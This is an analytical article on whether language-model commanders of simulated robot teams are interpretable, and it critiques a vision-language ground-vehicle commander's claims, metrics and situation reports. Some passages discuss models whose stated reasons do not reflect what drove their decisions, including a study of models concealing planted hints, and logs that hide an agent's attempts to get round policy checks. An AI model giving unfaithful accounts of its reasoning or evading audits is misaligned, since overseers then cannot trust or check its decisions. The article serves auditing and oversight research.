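# Are Language-Model Command Decisions Interpretable? Semantic Interfaces and the Auditing of Multi-Agent Plans

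## What it means to call a command decision interpretable

Some systems that control a team of robots, or one side in a war game, put a language model in command. Software first describes the scene in words, such as which units are where, who can see whom, and which part of the map is crowded. The model then uses this description to give every unit an order. Both the description and the orders are in words a person can follow, and system designers commonly call the decisions interpretable.

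A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions and write instructions. A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. A planner is a program that works out a course of action before anyone carries it out. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, making choices that led to more reward more likely.

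In *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2025) use the term "scalable and interpretable" for their form of order, which directs simulated ground vehicles that fight in teams. They contrast it with reinforcement learning, in which an opaque network determines the controller's behaviour.

In these systems, the commander is the language model that plans for the whole team. It works through a semantic interface, a layer of words and structured fields. It receives a situation report describing units, their local relations and the regions of the map, and it issues orders, each with fields such as a unit's identifier, an action type and a waypoint. A lower-level controller, the executor, turns each order into movement. Many commanders also output stated reasons, or a chain of thought, before or alongside the decision.

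### Four properties under one word

Researchers have complained that "interpretable" has no fixed meaning for about as long as the current wave of machine learning has lasted. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically" and that the word covered several distinct ideas. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations produced after the fact, and asked anyone claiming interpretability to define it first. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability broadly, as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and argued that the evaluation has to match the particular claim. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished readability, plausibility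 and faithfulness, which they thought researchers were conflating at some risk to users. The usage remains unsettled, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's categories and describes a term that researchers often treat as a single property.

For command decisions, four properties matter.

Readability is the least demanding standard, requiring only that a person can understand the record. A semantic interface provides most of this without extra work, at least while the team is small. A readable record can easily seem plausible, meaning that it looks convincing as an explanation whether or not it is true of the model.

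Simulatability is a person's ability to predict a model's output from the input and an explanation. Lipton's stricter version requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. This rules out any language model, since even the small one that Wang and colleagues use for planning has about three billion parameters. The looser version comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed showing people an explanation and an input and asking them what the model will do, or what would have to change for it to do something else. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports such tests on five explanation methods. Only two clearly improved people's predictions, each in one setting, and users' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them. So operators' high ratings of a commander's reasons are poor evidence that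 the operators could predict its next order.

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg treat it as a matter of degree, since any explanation short of the full computation loses something. They also hold that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because a person who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Even when a system was designed to be interpretable, the faithfulness of its explanations has to be verified.

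Auditability is a property of the record more than of the model. Someone outside the system must be able to use the record to check a decision and locate a fault. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) frames this as a requirement that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after the run. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides auditability into five questions for the auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The paper also proves that if the log's format leaves out a field that a rule depends on, compliance with that rule is undecidable, however many events the log holds. For example, if a rule forbids vehicles from entering a certain zone without human approval, an auditor cannot determine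 whether anyone broke it from a log with no field for approvals.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) points out that tools that show every step of an agent's run still leave reviewers to work out which steps mattered for a given conclusion.

The reason given for an order can be readable without being faithful, useful for prediction, or possible to check afterwards. Suppose a commander orders vehicle 3 to support vehicle 2, and the stated reason is that vehicle 2 is outnumbered at the north exit. Suppose the commander actually picked vehicle 3 because the situation report listed it last, a habit left over from training, and a separate text generator supplied the reason. The reason is then unfaithful. It also misleads anyone using it to predict the next order, because they would expect vehicle 3 to stay put once vehicle 2 is safe, but the commander would send it anyway. If the log contains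 the order and the reason but not the situation report or the camera image, nobody can establish afterwards whether vehicle 2 was outnumbered.

A system can generate explanations separately from its decisions. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model learned by reinforcement to choose actions, while another learned to explain them by imitating what human players had said. The second model's explanations could sound right but have little to do with why the first model chose an action.

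One of these properties can be present without another in other cases too. An enormous list of written rules is a perfectly faithful account of the controller that runs on it, yet no person can simulate it. A log with no reasons in it can be quite auditable for whether a vehicle entered a forbidden zone, but it is less useful for finding out why the commander sent the vehicle there. Nian and colleagues blur this distinction a little when they suggest that interpretability is largely covered by how many of the required fields survive for each recorded action, since every field in the example above could survive and the reason would still be false.

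### The links between world and action

A command decision passes through a chain of stages: the world, the situation report, the stated reasons, the orders, and the actions. Drawing it as a chain assumes mediation, which means that one stage influences a later stage only through the stage recorded between them. If the commander also receives the camera image, or carries over a memory of earlier turns that is missing from the log, the orders may not have come from the report, even if the report is accurate.

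An audit can fail at any link. The table carries on with vehicle 3.

| Link | A possible failure | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| World to report | The report places three opponents at the north exit, and there is one | Accuracy of the report against ground truth |
| Report to orders | Vehicle 3 would have received the same order whatever the report contained | Intervention tests on the report |
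| Stated reasons to orders | The reason mentions the exit, but the order of the list decided | Intervention tests on the reasons |
| Orders against the rules | Vehicle 3 lacks the battery charge to reach the exit | Plan validation |
| Orders to actions | Collision avoidance in the executor sends vehicle 3 somewhere else | Tracing of actions back to orders |
| Record to human reader | Every entry is there and the reader still misses the fault | Error-finding by people |

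Ground truth is easy to get in a simulator, which tracks where everything is, but hard to get in the field. It matters because when a commander correctly follows a false report, every later step in the record looks in order. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) tested falsified reports, bursts of lost messages and limited radio range in a simulated perimeter-defense game. These disruptions raised the rate at which intruders got past the defenders by 10 to 18 percentage points for a team under a central language-model commander, and by at most 5 points for a team that settled its assignments by an auction among its members.

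An intervention test changes one recorded item, reruns the later stages, and checks whether the output changes as it should. The test is useful because its result can count against the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires this of any check, since passing a check that could never refute the explanation means nothing. Results on stated reasons look mixed so far. Deleting them changed a drone scheduler's assignment in all ten prompts in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026). In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) found that 12 freely downloadable models acknowledged a planted hint in only 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. These findings are compatible because a text can influence a decision and still leave out something else that influenced it.

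A plan validator is a program that checks each step of a plan against an explicit specification of what is allowed and what each action does, so it needs no theory of how the language model works. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) lists constraints that a sensible-sounding proposal can violate, including a robot's capabilities, its remaining energy, the required order of tasks and safety boundaries. A validator catches these violations if someone has written down the constraints. It does not explain why the commander chose one valid command over another.

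Tracing works backward from what a unit did to its cause. Nian and colleagues describe an office agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message, gets approval and sends it. If the log contains only the final email, an investigator cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the policy. The same problem arises when a vehicle reaches its waypoint after two blocked attempts and the log shows only the arrival. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, sets a standard that also suits command decisions. Records should let an investigator reconstruct a single decision, and trace a fault to the agent that introduced it and to every decision it affected. Investigators also need to test the agent's own account of what it did.

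The last kind of evidence is the most direct. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose testing the system's intended users on their real task and measuring, for instance, whether an explanation helps them identify errors. Their baseline is how well explanations written by humans help other people do the same task. For a commander, this would mean planting faults in the records of past missions and seeing whether experienced operators find them.

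If people can use a system's explanations to find its errors, that is evidence that the system can be audited in practice. Showing that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the system decided, requires a separate test. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words as its explanation. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the system because they learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighting never reflects how the system decided.

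### Why winning is not evidence

The usual measure of a commander is whether its team succeeds. There is an argument, which goes back to Lipton, against using this to measure interpretability. Ordinary performance scores are calculated from only the outputs and the right answers. People ask for interpretability when those scores leave out something they care about, so a higher score cannot satisfy them.

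The results of Wang and colleagues show the problem with inferring interpretability from win rates. Their commander won 83% of its games against a rule-based opponent and 80% against one trained by reinforcement learning. They also ran a rule-based team and a reinforcement-learning team against the same two opponents. The reinforcement-learning team won more often than the rule-based team against the rule-based opponent (67% to 58%), but less often against the reinforcement-learning opponent (56% to 72%). If winning measured interpretability, the opaque network would be more interpretable than the rules when playing one opponent and less interpretable when playing the other, even though neither the network nor the rules had changed.

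Individual games have the same problem. In one illustrated game, the situation report gave wrong coordinates for two of the team's own vehicles, which directly affected their orders. The team still eliminated opponents. The designers take this as a sign that the commander tolerates noise, which is fair if the question is robustness. For an auditor, however, the game combines a false record with a success. A run can also fail after a correct intermediate result. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), one task required a commander to add numbers from three signs and then send a drone to the matching goal. One model got the sum right but failed to bring a drone to the goal. A success rate scores this run zero, the same as a run with the wrong sum, although the failure occurred at a different step.

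Ablations remove a component and measure the loss. When Wang and colleagues had a single vision-language model both describe the scene and make the decisions, the win rate against the rule-based opponent fell from 83% to 67%, which is decent evidence that dividing the work helps. But their explanation is that the vision model describes scenes better when it doesn't also have to reason about tactics and write long outputs, and this could be true whether or not any particular order followed from the report.

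In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim listed inferring interpretability from usefulness as one of the field's two standard ways of evaluating interpretability. Researchers still make this inference. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the stated reasons being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous robots, for which they added manual checks.

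Papers on coordinating several agents base their claims of interpretability on different grounds. In *Safe and Interpretable Multimodal Path Planning for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Shi, Ye and colleagues (2026) have a vision-language model write short programs that edit a robot's path, and hold that these programs help people understand why a plan succeeded or failed. A planner checks each edit before the robot moves, which is evidence about safety but not about what people understand. In *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026) argue from the architecture that agents sharing one explicit model of their world will behave in explainable and verifiable ways, though they consider robotics in unknown spaces a poor fit for this architecture.

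Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the barest sense of "interpretable" in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios*, which describes a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. They write that orders in the form of a unit, an action and a target ensure "determinism and interpretability". Their experiments measure win rate, game length, response time and the amount of text the model processes, but not interpretability. The prompt forbids the model from adding explanations, and its orders give actions as code numbers, so a reader needs the list of codes to see what a unit was told to do.

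## A vision-language commander for ground vehicles, step by step

Wang and colleagues claim interpretability more plainly than most, and their commander is simple enough to follow from the camera to the order.

### From the overhead image to the orders

Two teams of five driverless ground vehicles fight in a simulated 30-by-16-metre arena with square obstacles that block both movement and sight. The vehicles have identical abilities and start at random positions. They drive at up to 2 metres per second and can hit an opponent only within 1 metre and inside a limited field of view. A vehicle that is hit stops and becomes another obstacle. The game ends when one team has no vehicles left or after 2,000 steps (200 seconds). Wang and colleagues compare the task to the computer game Frozen Synapse, where players win by reading the whole situation during a planning phase and predicting what will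 happen next.

A camera above the arena captures the whole scene. The image goes to a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, with about seven billion parameters. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists the ability to mark an object's location with a box or a point as a standout feature, and much of this job requires that ability.

The model turns the picture into the situation report, S, which has three levels:

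- The unit level gives each vehicle's coordinates, team and status.
- The local level covers relations between neighbours, such as who can see whom, where the nearby opponents are and which obstacles are in the way.
- The region level divides the map into areas. For each area it describes how the two teams are distributed and gives a judgement, in words, of how things stand there.

A smaller language model, with about three billion parameters, reads the report and writes the orders. Wang and colleagues write this step as

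$$L : S(t) \mapsto U(t) = \{u_{a_1}(t), \dots, u_{a_N}(t)\}, \qquad u_{a_i}(t) = (a_i, \tau_i, \tilde{p}_i)$$

where L is the language model, t is the time step and U(t) is the set of orders for the team's N vehicles. Each order is a triple of the vehicle $a_i$, an action type $\tau_i$ and the next waypoint $\tilde{p}_i$. The action types include Attack, Support, Retreat, Intercept, Lure and Cooperate. A conventional motion controller and path planner, the same for both teams, then move the vehicle.

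In an invented example, the unit level might list vehicle 3 at (12, 7) and vehicle 2 at (15, 11). The local level might show that vehicle 2 can see two opponents and has no ally beside it, and the region level might mark the north exit as contested. The planner could then order vehicle 3 to Support, with a waypoint at (14, 10).

The planner never receives the picture, which is this design's best feature for an auditor. All its information about the current scene comes from the report, and the formula has no term for a memory of earlier turns. So the architecture, at least as Wang and colleagues describe it, ensures that the picture can affect the orders only through the report. An auditor could edit one line of the report, rerun a small model and look at the new orders. This isn't possible in the same way when a single vision-language model does both jobs, because the picture can then affect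 the orders directly, whatever the written description contains. Wang and colleagues argue for splitting the work on grounds of speed and performance, and don't mention the advantage for auditing, which may be the better argument.

A Support order has no field for the vehicle that needs support, and an Attack order has no field for the target, although the rules behind the training examples name both. A reader has to infer them from the waypoint or from the stated reasons, which the planner learned to write but the formula doesn't include. Wang and colleagues also don't explain what the action type does once an order reaches a vehicle. If the executor drives to (14, 10) the same way for Support as for Lure, the action type has no effect on what the vehicle does, even though it is the part of the order that means most to a human reader.

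The commander also takes about 15 seconds per decision, long enough for a vehicle at top speed to travel the arena's full 30-metre length. A 200-second game therefore allows about 13 decisions. Wang and colleagues do not state whether the simulated clock stops while the models run. If it keeps running, an accurate report can be badly out of date by the time the order arrives, and nobody could tell from a log without timestamps.

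### Training with a rule-based teacher

Wang and colleagues trained both models for this game using an expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules. It scores the threat from each opponent, the danger to each ally and the cost of each possible attack, then uses eleven prioritised rules to turn those scores into actions. The program runs only during training, so its rules don't limit what the commander can order in a game.

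Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one job. Wang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones. The vision-language model went through two rounds. In the first, they let the part that processes images adapt so that it learned what the arena looks like. In the second, they froze that part and trained the rest to assess the situation and write the structured report. The planner also went through two rounds, learning first from worked examples of reasoning and then from preferred decisions, through a method called direct preference optimisation.

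*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to train a language model on people's preferences without first building a separate model of what people prefer. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe each training example as a prompt $x$ with two responses, a chosen one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. For each response, training measures how far the model has moved from a frozen reference model, usually a copy made just before this round:

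$$d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability from the reference model. Training then minimises the average over all examples of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model close to the reference. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more likely, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. For the commander, the preferences came from the expert system, not from people.

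Because the planner was trained this way, its stated reasons may not be the actual reasons for its orders. When the expert system's explanation for an order is that a vehicle is in danger, the explanation is true, because a danger score crossed a threshold and triggered a rule. The planner learned to write similar explanations by imitation, but it contains no danger score or rule and may have reached its order another way.

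The preference round does not fix this. The loss depends only on how probable each whole response is. If a response consists of reasons followed by orders, training treats them as one string, and the loss does not reward reasons for matching whatever produced the orders. This is still a little better than the system Lipton described, where one model acted and a separate model explained. Here a single network writes both, so the reasons could influence the orders that follow them.

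Wang and colleagues list three fine-tuning targets: the survival rate, the share of actions from the commander, and the ratio of the two. They don't explain how they used these figures in training. None of the three figures measures whether anyone can understand or check a decision.

### The games and their results

Wang and colleagues ran ten independent experiments for each pairing of teams. The opponents used either a rule-based controller or one trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the results for all six kinds of team that faced them, including the versions with parts removed.

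| Team | Wins against rules | Wins against learned controller | Survival share against rules | Survival share against learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 58% | 72% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67% | 56% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| One vision-language model, no expert training | 63% | 67% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| One vision-language model, expert training | 67% | 71% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
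| Two models, no expert training | 67% | 71% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Two models, expert training (the full commander) | 83% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Wang and colleagues describe the survival share as the average proportion of allies that survive, but their formula divides the number of surviving allies by the number of survivors on both sides. An average of 4.5 surviving allies and 0.5 surviving opponents gives 0.90, and so does an average of 1.8 allies and 0.2 opponents. A share of 0.90 therefore does not necessarily mean that nine in ten of the commander's vehicles survived.

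Removing the expert training lowered the two-model commander's win rate by 16 percentage points against the rule-based opponent and 9 against the learned one. Decisions also took longer, at 24.8 and 29.4 seconds instead of 15.4 and 14.5. Keeping the training but using one model for everything led to the same win rates as removing the training. Against the learned opponent, both reduced versions did slightly worse than the plain rule-based team, so the commander outperformed that team there only when it had both the expert training and two models.

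Wang and colleagues conclude from this that the expert system's examples of reasoning help to stabilise the planner's tactical reasoning. The ablation can't support a conclusion that specific, because it removes all the expert training at once, both the worked reasoning and the preferred decisions. Training a version on orders alone would have separated the two. If that version had won as often as the fully trained one, the example reasoning would seem unnecessary.

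The number of games behind each win rate is also unclear. If each of the ten experiments were one game, every win rate would be a multiple of 10%, but only one of the twelve in the table is. Leaving out games that ran out of time could explain 83% (five wins in six) and 71% (five in seven), but not 58% or 72%, because no number of wins out of ten or fewer games rounds to either figure. Each experiment may therefore have contained several games, or the scoring may have been more complicated than wins and losses. Wang and colleagues refer to an earlier section for definitions of their measures, but that section does not define the win rate, and they don't explain how they scored a game that reached the time limit with vehicles left on both sides.

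The precision of the results depends heavily on the missing number of games. For an 80% win rate, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97% over ten games and from about 71% to 87% over 100. Wang and colleagues report no margins of error in their results tables.

The table provides a rough check on the noise, because in two of the pairings a type of controller played against its own type. If both sides ran the same controller, the survival share should be near 0.5 by symmetry. For the learned controllers it was 0.67, meaning one side had twice as many survivors as the other. Either chance moved the figure that far or the two sides differed in some way that Wang and colleagues do not describe. Against the learned opponent, the full commander's survival share is only 0.01 higher than the expert-trained single model's. The full commander has the best figure in every column,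 so it probably does play better than the alternatives, but it is hard to say how much better.

Its advantage also shrank in bigger games. Wang and colleagues tested the models they had trained on five-against-five games in seven-against-seven and nine-against-nine games. The survival share dropped to between 0.49 and 0.67 for both the full commander and the single model, where 0.5 is parity. Decisions also took longer as the teams grew. Wang and colleagues report no win rates for these games. They nevertheless describe the results as evidence of robustness in large-scale deployment, presumably because the report's accuracy held up fairly well.

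### The interpretability claims beside the evidence

In their introduction, Wang and colleagues argue that rule-based controllers make transparent decisions but adapt badly, because designers have to keep adding rules as the opponent's tactics change. They consider reinforcement learning more adaptable but opaque. On this account, a language-model commander has to be more adaptable than rules and more interpretable than a learned network. They played their commander against two kinds of opponent, which is at least a partial test of adaptability, but they ran no corresponding test of interpretability.

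| What Wang and colleagues claim | What they offer in support |
|---|---|
| The report is better when a separate model does the planning | Precision and recall of the report |
| Two models decide faster than one | Seconds per decision |
| The commander plays better than rules or a learned controller | Win rates and survival shares |
| Expert training improves the planning | The version without it |
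| The design scales to larger teams | Accuracy, speed and survival with seven and nine vehicles a side |
| The planner tolerates errors in the report | One annotated game |
| The form of the orders makes decisions interpretable | No measurement |
| The planner weighs priorities, where a reactive controller responds locally | No measurement of how it chooses |
| The process reflects how human commanders think | No comparison with human commanders |

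Wang and colleagues could easily have tested the contrast with reactive controllers. A reactive controller responds only to its surroundings, so it should give vehicle 3 the same instruction whatever happens at the far end of the arena, while a planner that accounts for the whole team's needs should sometimes change that instruction. They could have edited the region level of the report, left everything near vehicle 3 the same, and counted how often its instruction changed.

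Only the illustrated game with the two misplaced vehicles bears on interpretability. Wang and colleagues reproduce what the models wrote at several moments, with correct passages in green and wrong ones in red. They say the wrong coordinates in the report affected the orders, which is a causal claim. They could have tested it in seconds by correcting the coordinates and running the planner again, but they don't report doing so.

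In the last scene, the planner sends two vehicles separately around the obstacles, and they end up encircling two opponents. According to Wang and colleagues, the alternative was a joint strike on a single opponent from the upper exit. They think the encirclement shows tactical potential beyond that of expert systems, and they treat the later elimination of opponents as confirmation. The encirclement may well have been deliberate, but the planner could also have produced it by choosing each vehicle's actions separately, with no plan to surround anyone. The later elimination of opponents is consistent with both explanations. A companion chart of each vehicle's actions over time has a category labelled "decision failure", which Wang and colleagues never explain.

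The game shows that people can read the record, and that someone who knows the true positions can find a fault in it. This is an advantage over a network that turns the picture straight into steering commands, where an investigator would have no obvious place to look for two misplaced vehicles. But the people who found the fault had designed the system and could check the record against the simulator's coordinates. They also don't explain how they chose this game.

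The research group behind the commander also called an earlier controller interpretable. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Rule-Based Conflict-Free Decision Framework in Swarm Confrontation*, which has the same corresponding author, Lei Chen. They credit rule-based methods with an "interpretable advantage" and warn that deep learning makes a controller harder for observers to interpret. Their own controller moves each vehicle between five named states, such as searching, tracking and escaping, and a neural network calculates the probability of each move. In both systems a person can see which named option the controller took, but a neural network determines why it took that one. If this makes a decision interpretable, then so would attaching readable labels to the outputs of almost any network.

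None of this is unusual for the field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search that found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 mentioned some kind of evaluation with people in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested a method on people. A search of titles and abstracts will miss some studies, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the figure only to 7%. They also cite a smaller survey by Wells and Bednarz on explainable reinforcement learning, which is closer to the subject of command. In that survey, 17 of 25 papers had no user testing.

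Suh and colleagues' description of the untested papers fits the commander closely. Such papers nearly always report how well the algorithm performs, and sometimes add a few example outputs. Some researchers argued that their method needed no human study because it was explainable by design. Others took it as obvious that an explanation in natural language would be clear, but Suh and colleagues reply that even a short text in a reader's own language can be confusing. They add that a human study has little value if it only asks people whether they find something explainable, or compares an explanation with an obviously bad one.

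The preprint on the commander, posted in July 2025, had not been revised as of that November. Two of its three authors presented a related system at a control conference in May 2026 (Wang and Chen, 2026, *Robust MLLM-Based Decision Making for Swarm Confrontation Under Uncertain Constraints*). The abstract reports better win rates and strategic efficiency than the baselines, and robustness to several kinds of uncertainty, but does not mention interpretability. The new system adds a component that predicts the vehicles' trajectories to compensate for the model's response time. This deals with stale reports but gives an auditor another stage to account for, because the log must include any predicted position that an order depends on.

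## Whether the situation report matches the world

A false situation report can be as clear and detailed as a true one. If the report puts vehicle 3 at (12, 7) when the vehicle is actually at (12, 11), an order based on that entry may still look sensible, and someone who has only the report cannot find the mistake.

A reader can notice a possible error from the record alone only when the record contains the same fact twice. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) trains a language model to tell simulated delivery drones when to speed up or slow down. Its sample of the simulator's raw data describes one drone and two others ahead of it. A flag marks one of the two as flying the same route as the first drone, but their route numbers differ. That drone is also labelled the closest, at 1,075 metres, although the "second closest"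 is only 502 metres away. These may not be errors (the order would make sense as a ranking by distance to the next waypoint), but a reader with only the record can't tell which entry to believe. Most facts in a situation report appear only once, so an error in one of them doesn't produce a contradiction.

### How often the ground-vehicle report is wrong

Wang and colleagues give three scores for the accuracy of their commander's reports. Recall is the share of what is really there that the report includes, precision is the share of the report's contents that is really there, and the third score is a "hallucination rate". The last two columns below are subtractions.

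| Opponent | Version | Recall | Precision | Hallucination rate | 1 − recall | 1 − precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Single model | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Rule-based | Full commander | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Learned | Single model | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Learned | Full commander | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The hallucination rate equals one minus recall in every row of the table, so it may just be the rate of missed items under another name. A hallucination normally means something the model invented. Inventing a vehicle lowers precision but doesn't change recall, so the hallucination rate should track precision (the last column). If it does measure missed items, precision is the table's only measure of invention. Wang and colleagues don't give a formula for the rate or explain what counts as an item, which could be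 a vehicle, a vehicle at the right coordinates, or a statement about who can see whom. They also call the last column "accuracy" in one place and "precision" in another.

Scoring positions also requires a rule for how close is close enough. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out that the standard detection scores all depend on a threshold fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues report no threshold. Their vehicles can hit an opponent only within 1 metre, so a tolerance of 2 metres would accept positions that are wrong about whether an opponent is in range. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a large position error can also count twice, as a missed object at the true location and as an invented object at the reported one.

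Some of the errors in the table might be the same mistake counted twice. If every report on ten vehicles has exactly ten entries, each misplaced vehicle counts as both a miss and an invention, so recall equals precision, as it does for the full commander against the learned opponent. That fits Wang and colleagues' view that the hallucinations are mostly errors of location. The results against the rule-based opponent fit less well. With ten vehicles in the arena, a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.68 mean about 7.6 correct entries out of 11.2 in the average report, which is about one entry too many. The extras could be wrecks, since a vehicle that has been hit stays in the arena as an obstacle, but the published figures don't separate the types of error.

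A recall of 0.76 sounds tolerable for a single vehicle. For a whole report it is much worse. If recall refers to vehicles and the model misses each one independently, the chance that all ten appear is

$$0.76^{10} \approx 0.064$$

or about 6% of reports. At 0.79 it is about 9%. Wang and colleagues put accuracy at around 75% in their larger games, and if that figure is recall, a report on eighteen vehicles would be complete about 0.6% of the time.

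The misses are probably not independent, though. *PEM* (2023), which models perception errors in self-driving cars, lists several causes that objects in the same scene can share, including distance from the sensor and occlusion, where one object hides another. Wang and colleagues noticed location errors when vehicles were clustered, especially behind obstacles. A crowded area can cause errors in several entries while the rest of the report is accurate. An average recall of 0.76 could mean that no report is complete, if every report misses two or three vehicles, or that 76% are complete, if the model finds either every vehicle or none.

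Shared causes raise the true figure above 6%, but they also concentrate the errors where vehicles are close together. Vehicles must be within 1 metre to attack, so the report is likely to be least reliable during fighting, when the orders matter most.

### Why tolerating errors doesn't help the auditor

The situation report misplaced two vehicles in the game that Wang and colleagues annotated. They say the planner can tolerate such noise because it can rely on geometric relationships and on who can see whom, which the report mostly got right.

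This is plausible up to a point. If the report places vehicle 3 a metre too far north but correctly shows it behind an obstacle and out of sight, an order to go round the obstacle may still be good. But Wang and colleagues accept in their conclusion that errors in dense scenes will probably mislead the planner.

Even where the tolerance is real, it only helps the team win. The wrong coordinates stay in the log, so if vehicle 3 later collides with vehicle 2, an investigator who checks the log for their positions will get the wrong answer. Tolerance can also make the error harder to find, because a sensible order gives people no reason to check the coordinates behind it.

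### What the report leaves out

A report can also mislead when every entry is true. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model in command of two agents in a shooting game where two teams compete to hold a goal zone. The game software fills in the report from its own data, so the report has no perception errors. The software converts many of the numbers to labels. Health is HIGH above 66%, MEDIUM above 33% and LOW otherwise. Distances, on a scale from 0 to 1, are NEAR below 0.15, MID below 0.30 and FAR beyond that.

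The paper's sample report gives both a number and a label for health and for the distance to the goal. For a visible enemy, it gives only a label for the distance and omits which enemy it is and in what direction.

Suppose both agents are healthy and just outside the goal zone, and the report for each reads "enemy visible, NEAR". They might both be facing the same opponent while the other opponent is far away. One agent should then fight while the other enters the zone. Or each might be facing a different opponent. Both should then fight first, because the commander's instructions advise clearing threats before entering. If everything else is equal, the report is word for word the same in both situations, so a commander that relies on it alone can't consistently get both right.

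Researchers have long called this perceptual aliasing, a problem that *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) traces to work by Chrisman in 1992. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) includes a short proof of how much it costs. Let $O(S)$ be what the decision-maker observes in situation $S$, and let $Y(S)$ be the correct decision. If

$$O(S_1) = O(S_2) \quad\text{but}\quad Y(S_1) \neq Y(S_2)$$

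then any rule that uses only the observation must choose each option with the same probability in both situations. When there are two options and the situations are equally likely, the rule is right half the time. With more options to choose from, half is the best it can do. A more capable language model would not help, because the missing fact is not in its input.

There is a case for labels. Hösch and colleagues use them so that the model can reason about tactics, and Sharifi and colleagues want to make their model less sensitive to exact numbers. Labels do no harm if all the situations behind a given report call for the same order. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) derives a bound on the damage when they don't quite, for language-model agents in settings such as telecom customer service. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in the full situation $s$ and acting optimally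 afterwards. Suppose that, for every action, this cost differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between any two situations that share a description. Under some further conditions, if the agent chooses the action with the lowest average cost for each description, then

$$C_{\text{labels}} - C_{\text{best}} \le 2\varepsilon N$$

Here $C_{\text{labels}}$ is the expected total cost of choosing this way, $C_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest expected total cost that any way of choosing could achieve, and $N$ is the average number of decisions the agent makes. Choosing by the labels therefore adds at most $2\varepsilon$ per decision to the lowest achievable cost. A designer with a simulator could estimate $\varepsilon$ by collecting situations with identical reports and trying each order in all of them. Hösch and colleagues don't report such a test, and they list the lack of systematic prompt variation as a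 limitation.

Even with a small $\varepsilon$, an auditor could not recover the original distance. Sharifi and colleagues have a simple solution in which they print both the label and the distance. Their prompt describes another drone as "very safe (1774.78 m)", so a reader can see the measurement and disagree with the judgement.

Their prompt has a different gap, since it describes only the aircraft ahead, with a warning that there may be others behind. The written rules that supplied the correct answers for training include one about aircraft behind. When a drone is far from its next waypoint and already at its desired speed, it should hold that speed if nothing is near and accelerate if another drone is close behind. The prompt could be identical in both cases. (The sample data for the rules also covers only aircraft ahead, so it isn't clear how this rule could have applied.) *Towards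 Safe World Models* (2026) warns more generally that a fluent and factually plausible state report can still omit the observation that matters for a decision.

### Counting and locating with current models

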